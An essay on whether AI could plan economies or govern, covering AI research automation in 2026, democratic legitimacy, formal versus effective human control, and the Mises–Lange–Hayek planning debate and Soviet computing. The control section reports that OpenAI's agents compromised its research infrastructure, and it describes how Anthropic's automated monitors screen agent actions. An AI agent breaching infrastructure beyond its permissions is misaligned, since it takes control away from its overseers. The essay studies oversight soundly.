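# Whether advanced AI could govern societies or plan economies, and whether people keep the decisions about social change

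## Three questions about AI, planning and rule

Various writers have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what an economy produces and to make the rules people live under, jobs that markets and governments do now. Both proposals revive old disputes. Between 1920 and 1945, economists argued over whether a central authority could run an economy without market prices. Friedrich Hayek held that it could not run one well, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among many people. Philosophers since Plato have disputed whether knowing best gives anyone a right to rule. Historians and theorists of technology also debate whether people steer technical change at all or mostly adapt to it.

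These disputes raise three questions. Could an AI govern a society or plan an economy? Would it have the right to? Would people still decide what happens to them? It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

### What AI systems could do by late 2026

The best-documented case of people handing complex work to AI is AI research itself, where companies now use "agents", systems that carry out many-step tasks with little prompting. The American company OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the report, people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published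 on 18 November, estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's rival Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of the work it measured in which Claude operated with full autonomy.

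Both companies report their own figures and sell the systems those figures describe. OpenAI itself warned that part of its improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) noted. For Anthropic there is an outside check by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which investigated for eleven weeks with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that human researchers remained in control and used the models mainly as assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment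 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to running an economy. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where anyone can check the result. One test, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the findings. Success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI has done worse at open-ended work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of credit to answer the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors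 reviewed both results and rejected them. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them based on poor or synthetic data, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Two cases are limited evidence, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the work. Still, an economic plan can't be checked against a known answer either, so these failures are probably better evidence about planning than the CORE-Bench results are.

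### Dividing the steel

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 120,000 tonnes of spare steel this year and can use it for hospitals or railways. A hospital takes 2,400 tonnes and a kilometre of double track takes 240. The country can build fifty hospitals, 500 kilometres of track, or a mixture, and each hospital means ten fewer kilometres of track. Economists call those ten kilometres the hospital's opportunity cost, which is the best alternative that a choice rules out.

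In a market economy nobody works out this sum for the whole country. Each buyer compares the price of steel with what it is worth to them, without having to know about the other buyers. If a tonne sells for $800, a hospital builder who expects $900 of benefit from it will buy. A railway company that expects only $700 will look for a lighter design or lay less track. But buyers bid with the money they have, so a poor district that needs a hospital can lose the steel to a rich one that would like a faster train.

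Under central planning, one authority, rather than separate owners trading at market prices, decides what the economy produces and with which inputs. The planner still faces opportunity costs. If each hospital uses resources that could have built ten kilometres of track, the planner has to judge without market prices whether the hospital is worth giving up the track.

Whether an AI could plan an economy well depends on what it can find out and how fast, such as how much steel there is, which hospitals could use concrete frames instead, and how many patients and passengers each project would serve. It also depends on what counts as planning well. No amount of data can determine how many minutes off a commute are worth one hospital bed, so any claim that AI can plan well relies on a standard that must come from some other source.

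Suppose the AI is very good at this, and its plan allows more patients to be treated and more passengers to be carried than any plan the ministry's economists can devise. A mining town learns that its hospital has lost out to a junction two hundred kilometres away, which the town's taxes will still help fund. The residents may well ask who gave the AI authority over them, and telling them that the plan is excellent doesn't answer their question. They are asking about legitimacy, a ruler's right to rule, which is distinct from being competent, obeyed or popular. Some philosophers think that competence does much to establish this right, but they need an argument to show it. A right to decide doesn't guarantee competence either. A fairly elected parliament could properly vote to let an AI allocate the steel, and the AI could allocate it badly.

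Suppose next that a minister must sign the plan each quarter and that the law allows her to reject it. The plan runs to forty thousand lines. Her ministry dismissed its own planners years ago, nobody has prepared an alternative, and building sites will stand idle if she doesn't sign by Friday. She has formal control, which is the legal power to decide, but she lacks effective control, which is the practical ability to understand, refuse and change what is done. Neither the AI's competence nor her legal authority gives her that ability.

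In the opposite arrangement, a junta's generals could read every line of the plan, overrule the AI when it suits them and send the steel to military hospitals. People would be making the decisions, but only a few people, with no right to make them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described a milder version of this worry. He wants "people in charge and setting the goals", but he also expects data centres to take over the work of entire corporations, with a handful of people doing what once needed a huge organisation. He says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that the result would be "extremely concentrated power".

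The answers to these questions affect one another. If an AI plans badly, the main reason for putting it in charge disappears, and it is hard to see in what sense citizens still consent to a plan they have no practical way to refuse.

### Advising, deciding and setting goals

A lot depends on how much people let an AI decide. It may only advise, proposing how to divide the country's steel and explaining why, while a minister makes the choice. It may make decisions within goals that people have set. For instance, parliament might vote to put hospitals first until everyone lives within an hour of one, then let the AI distribute the steel without a person approving each allocation. Or the AI may set the goals itself, including whether the country should give priority to health care or transport.

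An AI can do more of the work unaided without setting the goals. Anthropic's 26% comes from the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. An AI at AL5 would identify a problem, work out a solution, then build, test and deploy it, but a company could still have told it at the start which kind of problem to look for. At OpenAI, the use of agents had grown in every category of research work, but as of August high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what they produced.

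The lines between these degrees of delegation are not sharp. Advice becomes a decision when the person receiving it cannot realistically say no, as is the case for the minister. Goals are also rarely complete. "Hospitals first" does not specify whether a rural clinic counts as a hospital, or whether a ward for the old has the same priority as a ward for children. The AI has to assume some weighting to finish the plan, and that weighting is itself a goal that nobody voted for.

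The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal think that a community cannot rightfully delegate the setting of its goals to AI. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between 'Governance of AI'* (2023), they distinguish two kinds of public body. Citizens directly authorise some bodies, such as an elected parliament, to settle the community's aims and make binding law. These bodies then delegate power to "mandated" bodies, such as a benefits office. Erman and Furendal have no objection in principle to a benefits office using AI to grant or refuse claims under existing law, and they allow that an AI might even become a mandated body itself. They reject AI as an authorised body, even if it would decide better than people do, because they see democracy as an ideal of self-determination and not only a method for reaching good decisions. This ideal requires that those who must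 follow the rules have had the chance to take part, as equals, in making them.

A critic could reply that citizens could vote to authorise an AI, much as they vote for members of parliament. Erman and Furendal answer that this assumes the agenda is already set, when citizens ought to decide the agenda together. Their answer seems too quick, because voters who elect a parliament also leave it free to take up new business for years at a time. The relevant difference must be something else, perhaps that members of parliament are citizens themselves and that voters can remove them. The argument also assumes that legitimacy requires some minimum of democracy, which a believer in rule by the wise would not accept.

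### Governance by AI and governance of AI

The phrase "AI governance" covers two different things, and Erman and Furendal's main purpose is to distinguish them. Governance by AI is the use of AI systems to govern people, as when an AI divides the steel. Public authorities already use such systems to process data, detect suspected fraud and decide on access to welfare benefits. Everyday recommendation systems are a gentler form, whose guidance people can turn down. Governance of AI is the regulation and steering of the technology, such as a law that obliges the company that built the steel-dividing system to publish its error rates. It includes laws such as the European Union's AI Act, along with the standards, ethical guidelines and codes of conduct that companies and international bodies write. A country can have a lot of governance by AI and almost no governance of AI, or the reverse.

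Both raise questions of legitimacy. Erman and Furendal compare the AI Act with Microsoft's internal principles for "responsible AI". The two sets of ideals are hard to tell apart, and Microsoft's might turn out to have more influence. But only the Act comes from institutions linked to European citizens by a chain of authorisation and delegation. Good rules for AI may therefore come from people with no right to impose them. Their longer treatment, *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), concludes that much of the existing global governance of AI lacks important properties that legitimacy requires.

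### Control on paper and in practice

AI companies offer an early example of how formal and effective control can differ, since they have the legal power to stop any of their agents but run far too many for people to watch. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about fifty reach a person, Mint reported. Anthropic's effective control therefore depends on whether software selects the right transcripts for people to see, though these figures do not show that the company has lost control of anything.

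Other figures from Anthropic suggest that people are still heavily involved in the work of AI agents. Agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, and the share of interactive sessions that went on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. These figures do not show whether the waiting ends in a considered decision or a quick click on "approve".

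OpenAI has had to halt or restrict some of its own AI work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service it used to train its models, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August it placed further limits on one model, Astra, because of early evidence that it might have critical capabilities for cyberattack. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, whose share rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, and OpenAI found that total use across the workloads it analysed was largely unchanged. The restriction served its purpose, which was to contain Astra rather than to reduce research as a whole. To slow the research itself, a government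 would have needed to control the computing power as well as the model.

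## 1920 to 1945: whether a planner can do without prices

The First World War gave some socialists a model of planning. Governments had told factories what to make and rationed the output, and Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist who had studied war economies, thought a country could do much the same in peacetime. In the title of his 1919 book, which translates as "Through the War Economy to the Economy in Kind", "in kind" means in physical units. A planning office would gather statistics on stocks, machines and needs, calculate in tonnes and hours, and choose between whole plans by comparing the living conditions each would bring. Neurath saw no need to reduce these conditions to a single sum of money, which in any case reflects what buyers can afford as well as what they need.

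The Viennese economist Ludwig von Mises answered Neurath in a lecture, which he published the following year as *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920). He argued that a socialist state would have no means of economic calculation, which is comparing alternative uses of scarce resources in a common unit. The state could learn from statistics in kind how much steel it had, but not whether it was wasting the steel.

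### Why Mises thought planners needed prices

Mises thought the difficulty for a socialist planner lay in choosing how to produce goods. He accepted that people could still trade consumer goods, even for money, and that if they swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, the rationing office would have to respect that rate. He also allowed that the planners might know exactly which goods people most urgently wanted. A society could decide without arithmetic that it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but somebody would still have to choose how to produce the wine.

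In this argument, the community under socialism owns all the capital goods, the machines and materials used to make other things. With only one owner, nobody exchanges these goods, so they have no money prices. Without prices, a planner with two methods of making the same product can't add up what each one uses and see which is cheaper.

Suppose, with invented figures, that builders can put up a clinic in two ways. A heavy frame takes 10 tonnes of steel and 400 hours of labour, while a light one takes 6 tonnes and 700 hours. If one design used less of both, the planner could choose it without prices. But the light frame saves 4 tonnes and takes 300 more hours, so it is better only if a tonne of steel is worth more than 75 hours of labour. That depends on the opportunity cost of each, which the planner can't find by measuring the quantities used. In a market, with steel at $800 a tonne and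 labour at $20 an hour, the heavy frame costs $16,000 and the light one $18,800. If steel rises to $2,000 a tonne, the heavy frame costs $28,000 and the light one $26,000, so the builder switches to the light frame.

Mises gave the example of a new railway. A planner has to judge whether the savings on transport would exceed the cost of building and maintaining the line. Both the savings and the cost consist of labour, iron, coal and machines, which nobody can add together without a common unit. The state could still order the railway built, but only on a vague estimate. Mises thought a household could manage this way, because one person can oversee everything from start to finish. But an industrial country has thousands of factories, most of which make things that only other factories use.

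Many socialists proposed hours of labour as the common unit. Mises gave the example of two products that each take ten hours in total. The first needs eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material that takes an hour per unit to extract. The second needs nine hours of direct work and one unit of the material. The two are equal in labour hours, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Labour also varies in quality, and Mises thought any rate for converting skilled hours into unskilled ones would be arbitrary unless a market had set it.

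Mises also considered letting state industries trade with one another, so that a coal syndicate would charge an iron syndicate for its coal. He argued that no real price could form unless each syndicate owned its means of production, which would be "workers' capitalism" instead of socialism. He did not consider state-owned firms in capitalist countries a counterexample, because they could take their prices from the private economy around them. He accepted that a completely unchanging economy could keep repeating a plan inherited from the market, but real economies always change.

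Mises's answer about the coal syndicate is the weakest part of his argument. He shows convincingly that a planner needs some rate at which steel trades off against labour, but he mostly asserts that only private owners can produce one. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already suggested in 1908 that such rates would follow from a large enough system of equations, though he thought nobody could solve it in practice. Jacek Kochanowicz recounts this in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises.

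Mises did not think he had shown that socialism was wrong. Someone who wanted it on ethical grounds and accepted being poorer for it had no reason to change their mind because of his argument.

### Lange's price-setting board

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist then teaching at the University of Michigan, challenged the weak step in 1936 and 1937. As Feiwel (1978) explains, Lange relied on an older distinction between two senses of "price". A price is ordinarily the ratio at which two goods exchange on a market, but in a wider sense it is "the terms on which alternatives are offered". Lange held that only the second kind is indispensable. The 75 hours per tonne in the clinic example is a price of this kind. Such terms follow from a set of preferences, either the planners' or the consumers', and knowledge of what can be made from what, whether or not there is a market.

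In Lange's scheme, the government owns the major industries and a central planning board sets their prices (Econlib, *Oskar Ryszard Lange*). Households choose what to buy. Managers take the posted prices as given, combine inputs in the cheapest way, and expand output until the marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, equals the price. The board raises a good's price when there is a shortage and lowers it when there is a surplus, so nobody has to solve Barone's equations. The economist Abba Lerner developed the scheme further.

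Lange has the board start from prices "chosen at random", in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. Suppose that when steel tubing is priced at p dollars a tonne, buyers order 100 − 2p tonnes a week and the plants produce 3p. If the board starts at $10, buyers order 80 tonnes and the plants produce 30, so the board raises the price. If it adds ten cents for every missing tonne, the next price is $15, at which buyers order 70 tonnes and the plants produce 45, and the price after that is $17.50. Each round halves the remaining shortage, and the price settles at $20, where buyers order 60 tonnes and the plants produce 60.

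The board did not need to know either formula, only that there was a shortage. At $20, the last tonne costs the plants $20 to make and is worth $20 to its buyer. The scheme is a serious answer to Mises because it supplies the comparison he said a socialist planner could not make.

The rule can fail if the board changes the price too much at each step. If it added forty cents per missing tonne, the price would jump from $10 to $30. That would produce a surplus of 50 tonnes, so the board would cut the price back to $10, and the cycle would repeat indefinitely. Even larger steps would make the swings grow. The safe step size depends on how strongly buyers and plants respond to price, which the board doesn't know at the outset. A real board would also be adjusting thousands of prices at once, and a change in one would shift demand for others.

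Lange claimed that incomes would be more equal under his scheme than under capitalism, because nobody would live off capital, and that long-term investment would not depend on investors' shifting opinions about the future. He also proposed, with some irony, that the planning board put up a statue of Mises for forcing socialists to take the problem seriously. No country adopted the scheme, including his native Poland, so nobody knows how it would have performed.

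### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, disputed how both sides had posed the problem. If a planner had all the relevant information, he wrote, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, and economists had already worked out the conditions the answer must satisfy. But the information is scattered, in pieces that are incomplete and often contradict one another. Solving the equations faster doesn't remove this difficulty, which is called the knowledge problem.

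Hayek granted that a panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in what people know about "the particular circumstances of time and place". One shipper makes his living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. Somebody else knows of a machine standing idle, or a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Facts like these go out of date quickly, and Hayek thought they could not reach a central authority as statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location or quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences.

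Hayek also thought that planners underestimated change. National totals look stable from one year to the next, but only because managers keep making adjustments, such as finding another supplier when one fails to deliver. These decisions have to rest with the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts but also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek asked how little of that wider knowledge such a person could get by with.

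Hayek argued that prices let people adjust to changes they know nothing about, and he used tin as his example. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of it disappears, tin becomes scarcer and its price goes up. The people who use tin don't need to know which happened. They use less of it or turn to substitutes, which makes the substitutes scarcer too, so the effect spreads to people who have never heard of the original cause. Hayek called it a "marvel" that tens of thousands of people could move in the right direction without an order from anyone, though he didn't claim that they would adjust perfectly.

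The tin example doesn't refute Lange by itself, because manufacturers would also save tin if a board raised its posted price. In a market, a trader who hears that a mine has closed can start buying tin that morning, which pushes up the price. Under Lange's rule, the price changes only after a shortage has appeared and the board has acted on it. Hayek's argument therefore also depends on the claim that many traders with something to gain will notice such changes sooner than an office will. That is plausible for tin, but perhaps less so for something like a national power grid, where the operator already sees most of what matters.

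In the essay, Hayek cites Lange and Lerner mainly as evidence that socialists now accepted the importance of prices, and he barely discusses Lange's scheme. He criticises Joseph Schumpeter at length for arguing that consumers, in valuing finished goods, also value the means of producing them. Hayek answers that this follows only for a mind that also knows all the conditions of supply.

### What the tubing example assumed

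The tubing example worked because it left out most of what worried Hayek. It treated steel tubing as one known good, but a hospital and an oil rig need different tubes, and somebody has to decide how many kinds to price. It also assumed that quality stays fixed, but a plant struggling with its costs could make its tube walls slightly thinner, and the board's figures would still show 60 tonnes.

The example also assumed that managers ordered only what they needed. Suppose instead that they expect shortages and order twice as much, and that they face no penalty for overspending. The board would keep raising the price until it reached about $28.60. Orders and output would then match at roughly 86 tonnes, so the market would look balanced to the board, but the buyers would use only 43 tonnes and store the rest.

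Finally, tastes and needs stayed the same while the board found the $20 price by trial and error. If a hospital programme adds 30 tonnes to demand at every price, supply and demand balance at $26 and 78 tonnes instead. A board that revises its prices once a quarter could take most of a year to get close to the new price, which could have changed again by then.

In markets too, sellers cut corners, buyers hoard, and demand shifts before prices have settled. Hayek argues that competition handles these problems better, because a buyer with a bad tube can go to another supplier and a firm that hoards is spending its own money. The example shows that Lange's board needs good reports as well as a good rule for changing prices, though it can't show whether Hayek is right.

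### Four objections, and whether computing power helps

Mises and Hayek raised at least four objections to planning, and a faster computer would not affect them all in the same way. But people often cite the two together as having shown that planning fails for lack of information.

Mises's calculation objection was that planners have no prices for capital goods. Computing power bears on this objection more directly than on the others. Once someone has specified the resources, the techniques and the goal, an optimisation program can work out how much an extra tonne of steel or hour of labour would contribute to the goal. Those figures give the exchange rate that the clinic's builders needed, without any sale. Mises's follower Joseph Salerno, in a postscript to the 1990 edition of Mises, insists that a planner with full knowledge of resources, techniques and consumers' wants would still be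 helpless, because there are too many possible combinations for a single human mind to survey. This seems to make the objection more vulnerable to computers, since they can handle more combinations than a person can.

How far a machine can reduce the work of calculating a plan is a practical question. In his foreword to the same edition, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev repeats his colleague Nikolai Fedorenko's quip that a fully checked plan for the following year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, reopened the debate from the socialist side, asking which of its conclusions had to change in light of later computing. Lange himself later put his hopes in computers. Salerno makes another argument, which faster computing would not answer. He says that when managers own nothing, their bids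 for machines and materials reflect whatever rewards the planners have set up, so any prices based on those bids are arbitrary.

Computers and networks can carry far more detail than the statistics Hayek had in mind. The shipper in his example could report his empty holds every hour, and the planner wouldn't have to average them with anyone else's. This weakens the part of Hayek's objection about statistics being too coarse. It does less to answer the problem of tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. In a later lecture, Hayek said that much of the relevant knowledge is an ability to spot certain conditions, which people could not "recite in detail or report to a government agency". More processing power doesn't help with knowledge that never reaches the computer, though some people now claim that AI can learn such know-how from examples.

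**Discovery.** Hayek took the argument further in his 1968 lecture, translated into English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002). He compared competition to a sporting event or an examination, which would be pointless if we knew the winner beforehand. Economists usually begin with a given stock of scarce goods, but Hayek objected that which things count as goods, and how scarce they are, are among the things competition has to discover. On this view, some of the data a planner lacks doesn't exist yet, such as the cost of a cheaper process that no firm has tried or the number of people who would buy a product that has never been offered.

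Hayek conceded that a society could produce more than the market does if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were available centrally and "could be entered into a computer". He thought this an unfair standard because we know of no way to reach it. More computing power would let a planner simulate more designs before building any, but it can't supply the result of a trial that nobody has run. A planner could pay rival teams to run the trials, which would bring back some competition, but the planner would then need a way to decide which team to shut down.

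The discovery objection is also the hardest to test, as Hayek admitted. If we don't know in advance what there is to discover, we can't measure how much of it competition has found. He thought we could only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and that history favoured the former. But such societies differ in many other respects, including how they choose their rulers, so the comparison is weaker than he made it sound. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) identifies two claims in this defence of markets: that competition makes the best use of the knowledge people already have, and that it is the best way to create more. Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

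**Incentives.** Even a planner with perfect prices needs people to act on them. Mises argued that the manager of a state firm can share in its gains but bears only moral responsibility for its losses, whereas an owner loses his own money. A committee would guard against reckless managers, but committees seldom back bold ideas. He anticipated the reply that salaried directors also run large private companies, and said that successful ones usually own shares or expect to. A socialist could answer that a state can also pay for results, though it would still have to decide which results are good.

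Econlib's *Russ and Pete's Excellent Adventure into the Socialist Calculation Debate* credits Hayek with showing that planners would lack the information they need even if everyone were perfectly motivated. *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* describes Hayek's view that a market price both conveys information about scarcity and motivates people to respond to it. Lange's board supplies the information but has to arrange the motivation separately. In 1940 Hayek had objected that checking the managers' calculations would take an army of controllers. Software could now do much of that checking, and could catch a plant that orders twice the tubing it needs, but it would not give the plant's manager a reason to risk her position on an untried process.

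### The market as an algorithm

In "Friedrich Hayek and the Market Algorithm" (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2017), the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi accept Hayek's picture of the market as a kind of algorithm that turns what scattered individuals know into prices and quantities, but they deny that this proves the case for laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets largely unregulated. Hayek's argument against central planning is easily mistaken for an argument for that policy. The post *The Understanding and Misunderstanding of Imperfect Information*, on the blog Uneasy Money, discusses a commentary on their paper and cautions that many readers miss distinctions that Hayek drew.

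I think that Bowles, Kirman and Sethi are right about the logic.

Even a procedure that processes information well can give poor results if some of the information never reaches it. Mises himself pointed out that a calculation of whether a waterworks would be profitable could not include the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil, except through lost tourist traffic. Prices also leave out the harm from a steel plant's smoke when nobody can charge the owner for it. They can mislead traders too. A trader who sees the price of tin rising may buy because she thinks that others know something, and if enough traders do the same, the price keeps rising without a shortage. A government can tax the smoke or restrict the speculation and still let can-makers respond to the price of tin.

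## 1939 to 2019: attempts to plan with computers

In 1939 a Soviet plywood enterprise asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide its timber among machines that handled some kinds of wood faster than others. The method he developed, linear programming, is now commonly used to schedule refineries, airlines and factories. As a by-product, it gives the exchange rates between inputs that Mises thought only a market could supply.

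### Accounting prices without a market

The market-anarchist website C4SS defines a linear program as a goal to maximise or minimise within a set of limits, where both the goal and the limits are linear. This means that twice the output takes twice the inputs and counts twice as much towards the goal.

The two clinic designs from the dispute over Mises provide a small example. A heavy frame takes 10 tonnes of steel and 400 hours of labour, and a light one takes 6 tonnes and 700 hours. Suppose a planner has 800 tonnes and 55,000 hours and wants as many clinics as possible. If every clinic has a heavy frame, the steel runs out after 80, with 23,000 hours left over. If every clinic has a light frame, the labour runs out after 78. The best plan is 50 of each, which uses all the steel and labour and gives 100 clinics.

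Now suppose the planner gets another 46 tonnes of steel. The planner can build seven more heavy clinics and four fewer light ones, which takes 46 more tonnes and no extra labour, for a gain of three clinics. If the planner gets 4,600 more hours of labour instead, the plan can include ten more light clinics and six fewer heavy ones, for a gain of four. The planner can therefore work out, without anyone buying or selling anything, that a tonne of steel is worth as much to this plan as 75 hours of labour.

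Kantorovich called these rates "objectively determined valuations", and Western economists call them shadow prices. They are accounting prices, which people use to compare options but don't pay. At 75 hours per tonne of steel, both frames total the equivalent of 1,150 hours. An engineer who invents a third frame, needing 8 tonnes and 500 hours, can calculate that its total is 1,100 and that it would improve the plan. She doesn't need to know how much steel the country has or what anyone else is building.

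This is a good answer to Mises's claim that a planner can't compare methods of production. But the accounting prices come out of the same calculation as the plan, so their accuracy depends on the figures that went in. If the country had 400 tonnes of steel instead of 800, the best plan would use only light frames and some labour would be idle, so an extra hour of labour would be worth nothing. A planner who has the wrong figure for steel will send every engineer the wrong price for labour.

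### How a false report spreads through a correct plan

Wassily Leontief, a Russian-born economist at Harvard, asked how much each industry must produce, given what people want and how much industries use of one another's products. He used an input-output table, which shows how much of each product is used up in making one unit of every other product. The following invented table describes an economy with only two products.

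| | To make one unit of steel | To make one unit of coal |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Coal used up | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Leontief's equation is x = Ax + d, where x is the total output of each product, A is the table, and d is final demand, meaning what people want for themselves. Ax is what the industries use up, so total output has to cover both industry's use and final demand.

If people want 60 units each of steel and coal, the economy must produce 120 units of each. The steelworks use 24 units of the steel and the mines use 36, which leaves 60. The steelworks burn 48 units of the coal and the mines burn 12, which also leaves 60.

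Suppose the managers of the steelworks, worried about late deliveries, report that they need 0.5 units of coal for each unit of steel when they need only 0.4. The plan now calls for about 126 units of steel and 137 of coal. The false report adds 12 units to the demand for coal at first, but digging those 12 units takes another 3.6 units of steel and 1.2 of coal. Making that steel takes more of both, and each further round adds less than the last. In total, the mines have to raise their output by 14%, though their managers reported honestly, and the steelworks finish the year with nearly 13 units of unneeded coal.

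Every row of the plan balances, so a planner who checks the arithmetic will find no errors. If neither industry could produce more than 120 units, the planner would cut households' coal from 60 units to 48, and the other 12 would sit in the steelworks' yard.

The planner could compare the steelworks with similar ones elsewhere, but those may be padding their requests too. If the planner trims every request by a fifth, honest managers have a reason to start padding theirs. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012) writes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that methods exist for planning with figures that are randomly wrong, provided the errors don't lean in one direction. But he says there is "no good mathematical way" to correct for people who lie about their resources and capacities.

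Soviet data caused problems even when nobody had falsified it. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, Said (2016) repeats a researcher's complaint, from a 1973 book on Soviet planning, that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% modelling. According to Shalizi, Kantorovich thought Leontief's tables were too crude for planning because each entry lumped together a huge part of the economy.

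### Glushkov's network

Several Soviet proposals for a national computer network were meant to collect better figures faster. The first came from Anatoly Kitov, a colonel who specialised in military computing. He suggested a chain of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and work on economic problems in peacetime. The historian Slava Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military disliked mixing military and economic work.

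Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a much larger network in 1962, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS. The historian Benjamin Peters describes the design in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The network would have had one centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other major cities, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other workplaces, all linked by telephone lines. Any terminal could have contacted any other without going through Moscow. Glushkov wanted to add electronic payments and eventually to do without money.

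According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, the system would still have made economic decisions by state plan rather than through a market, using computer models to predict where supply and demand would balance. Amusing Planet's *OGAS* (2026) also describes a more everyday ambition, which was to put people who did favours in return for vodka out of business by giving citizens a single service for booking cinema seats and train tickets.

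American officials took these plans seriously. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that self-teaching computers might control whole complexes of Soviet industries by 1970. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, visited the Soviet Union in 1964, and the only modern automated plant he could find was a champagne bottling plant. Gerovitch describes both episodes in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

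Glushkov put his plan to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. He estimated the cost at no less than 100 billion roubles and expected the savings to repay it five times over. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised their support but were absent when he arrived. According to The Calvert Journal, their absence emboldened the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, to push through a counterproposal. The party endorsed separate information systems for individual industries and enterprises, without the national network that Glushkov's plan was meant to create.

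Peters blames rivalry between ministries. The network would have come under the Central Statistical Administration, and Garbuzov did not want a rival of the Ministry of Finance to gain that much power. According to the MIT Press Bookstore's summary of his book, the network failed because of "unregulated competition among self-interested institutions", and the socialists behaved like capitalists while the Americans, with their state-funded network, behaved like socialists. Gerovitch puts more weight on resistance from officials at every level. Computerised decisions threatened them, and they wore the reform down with reviews, revisions and reorganisations.

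The two accounts are compatible, and both describe people protecting their positions. Neither says that the network was technically impossible or that it would have worked.

### Too few computers or too many bad figures

Inadequate computing power may be part of the reason Soviet planners failed. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) reports that in January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers and the United States had 62,500. Factories built only about 350 of the best Soviet model, the BESM-6, over twenty years. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, founded in 1963 to design the computerised planning system, got its first computer four years later and had to install it in a local high school. Its first network consisted of two machines.

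Baltic Worlds also reports that the institute's economists asked the Ministry of Defence to share the network it was building. The ministry replied that it was getting all the money it asked for, that the economists were getting nothing, and that if the two cooperated neither would get any. The institute then went back to mathematical models, or what Gerovitch calls "optimization on paper".

The Soviet Union never tried to run its economy by computer, so its collapse can't show that the attempt would have failed. Holland (1971), in *[Soviet Cybernetics Review], Vol. 1, No. 2*, reported that some 30 automated management systems for whole industries or sectors were under way. But Peters finds that by the 1980s the result was a collection of local factory systems that could not exchange data.

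Soviet managers had an incentive to hide what their plants could produce, because they earned bonuses for meeting targets and planners used this year's output in setting next year's target. If a plant with a target of 100 could make 110 and did, its manager would get her bonus and a target of 110 for next year. If it made only 102, she would still get the bonus and would keep some capacity in reserve. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who studied interviews with former Soviet managers, found in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957) that managers routinely held back output in this way and over-ordered materials.

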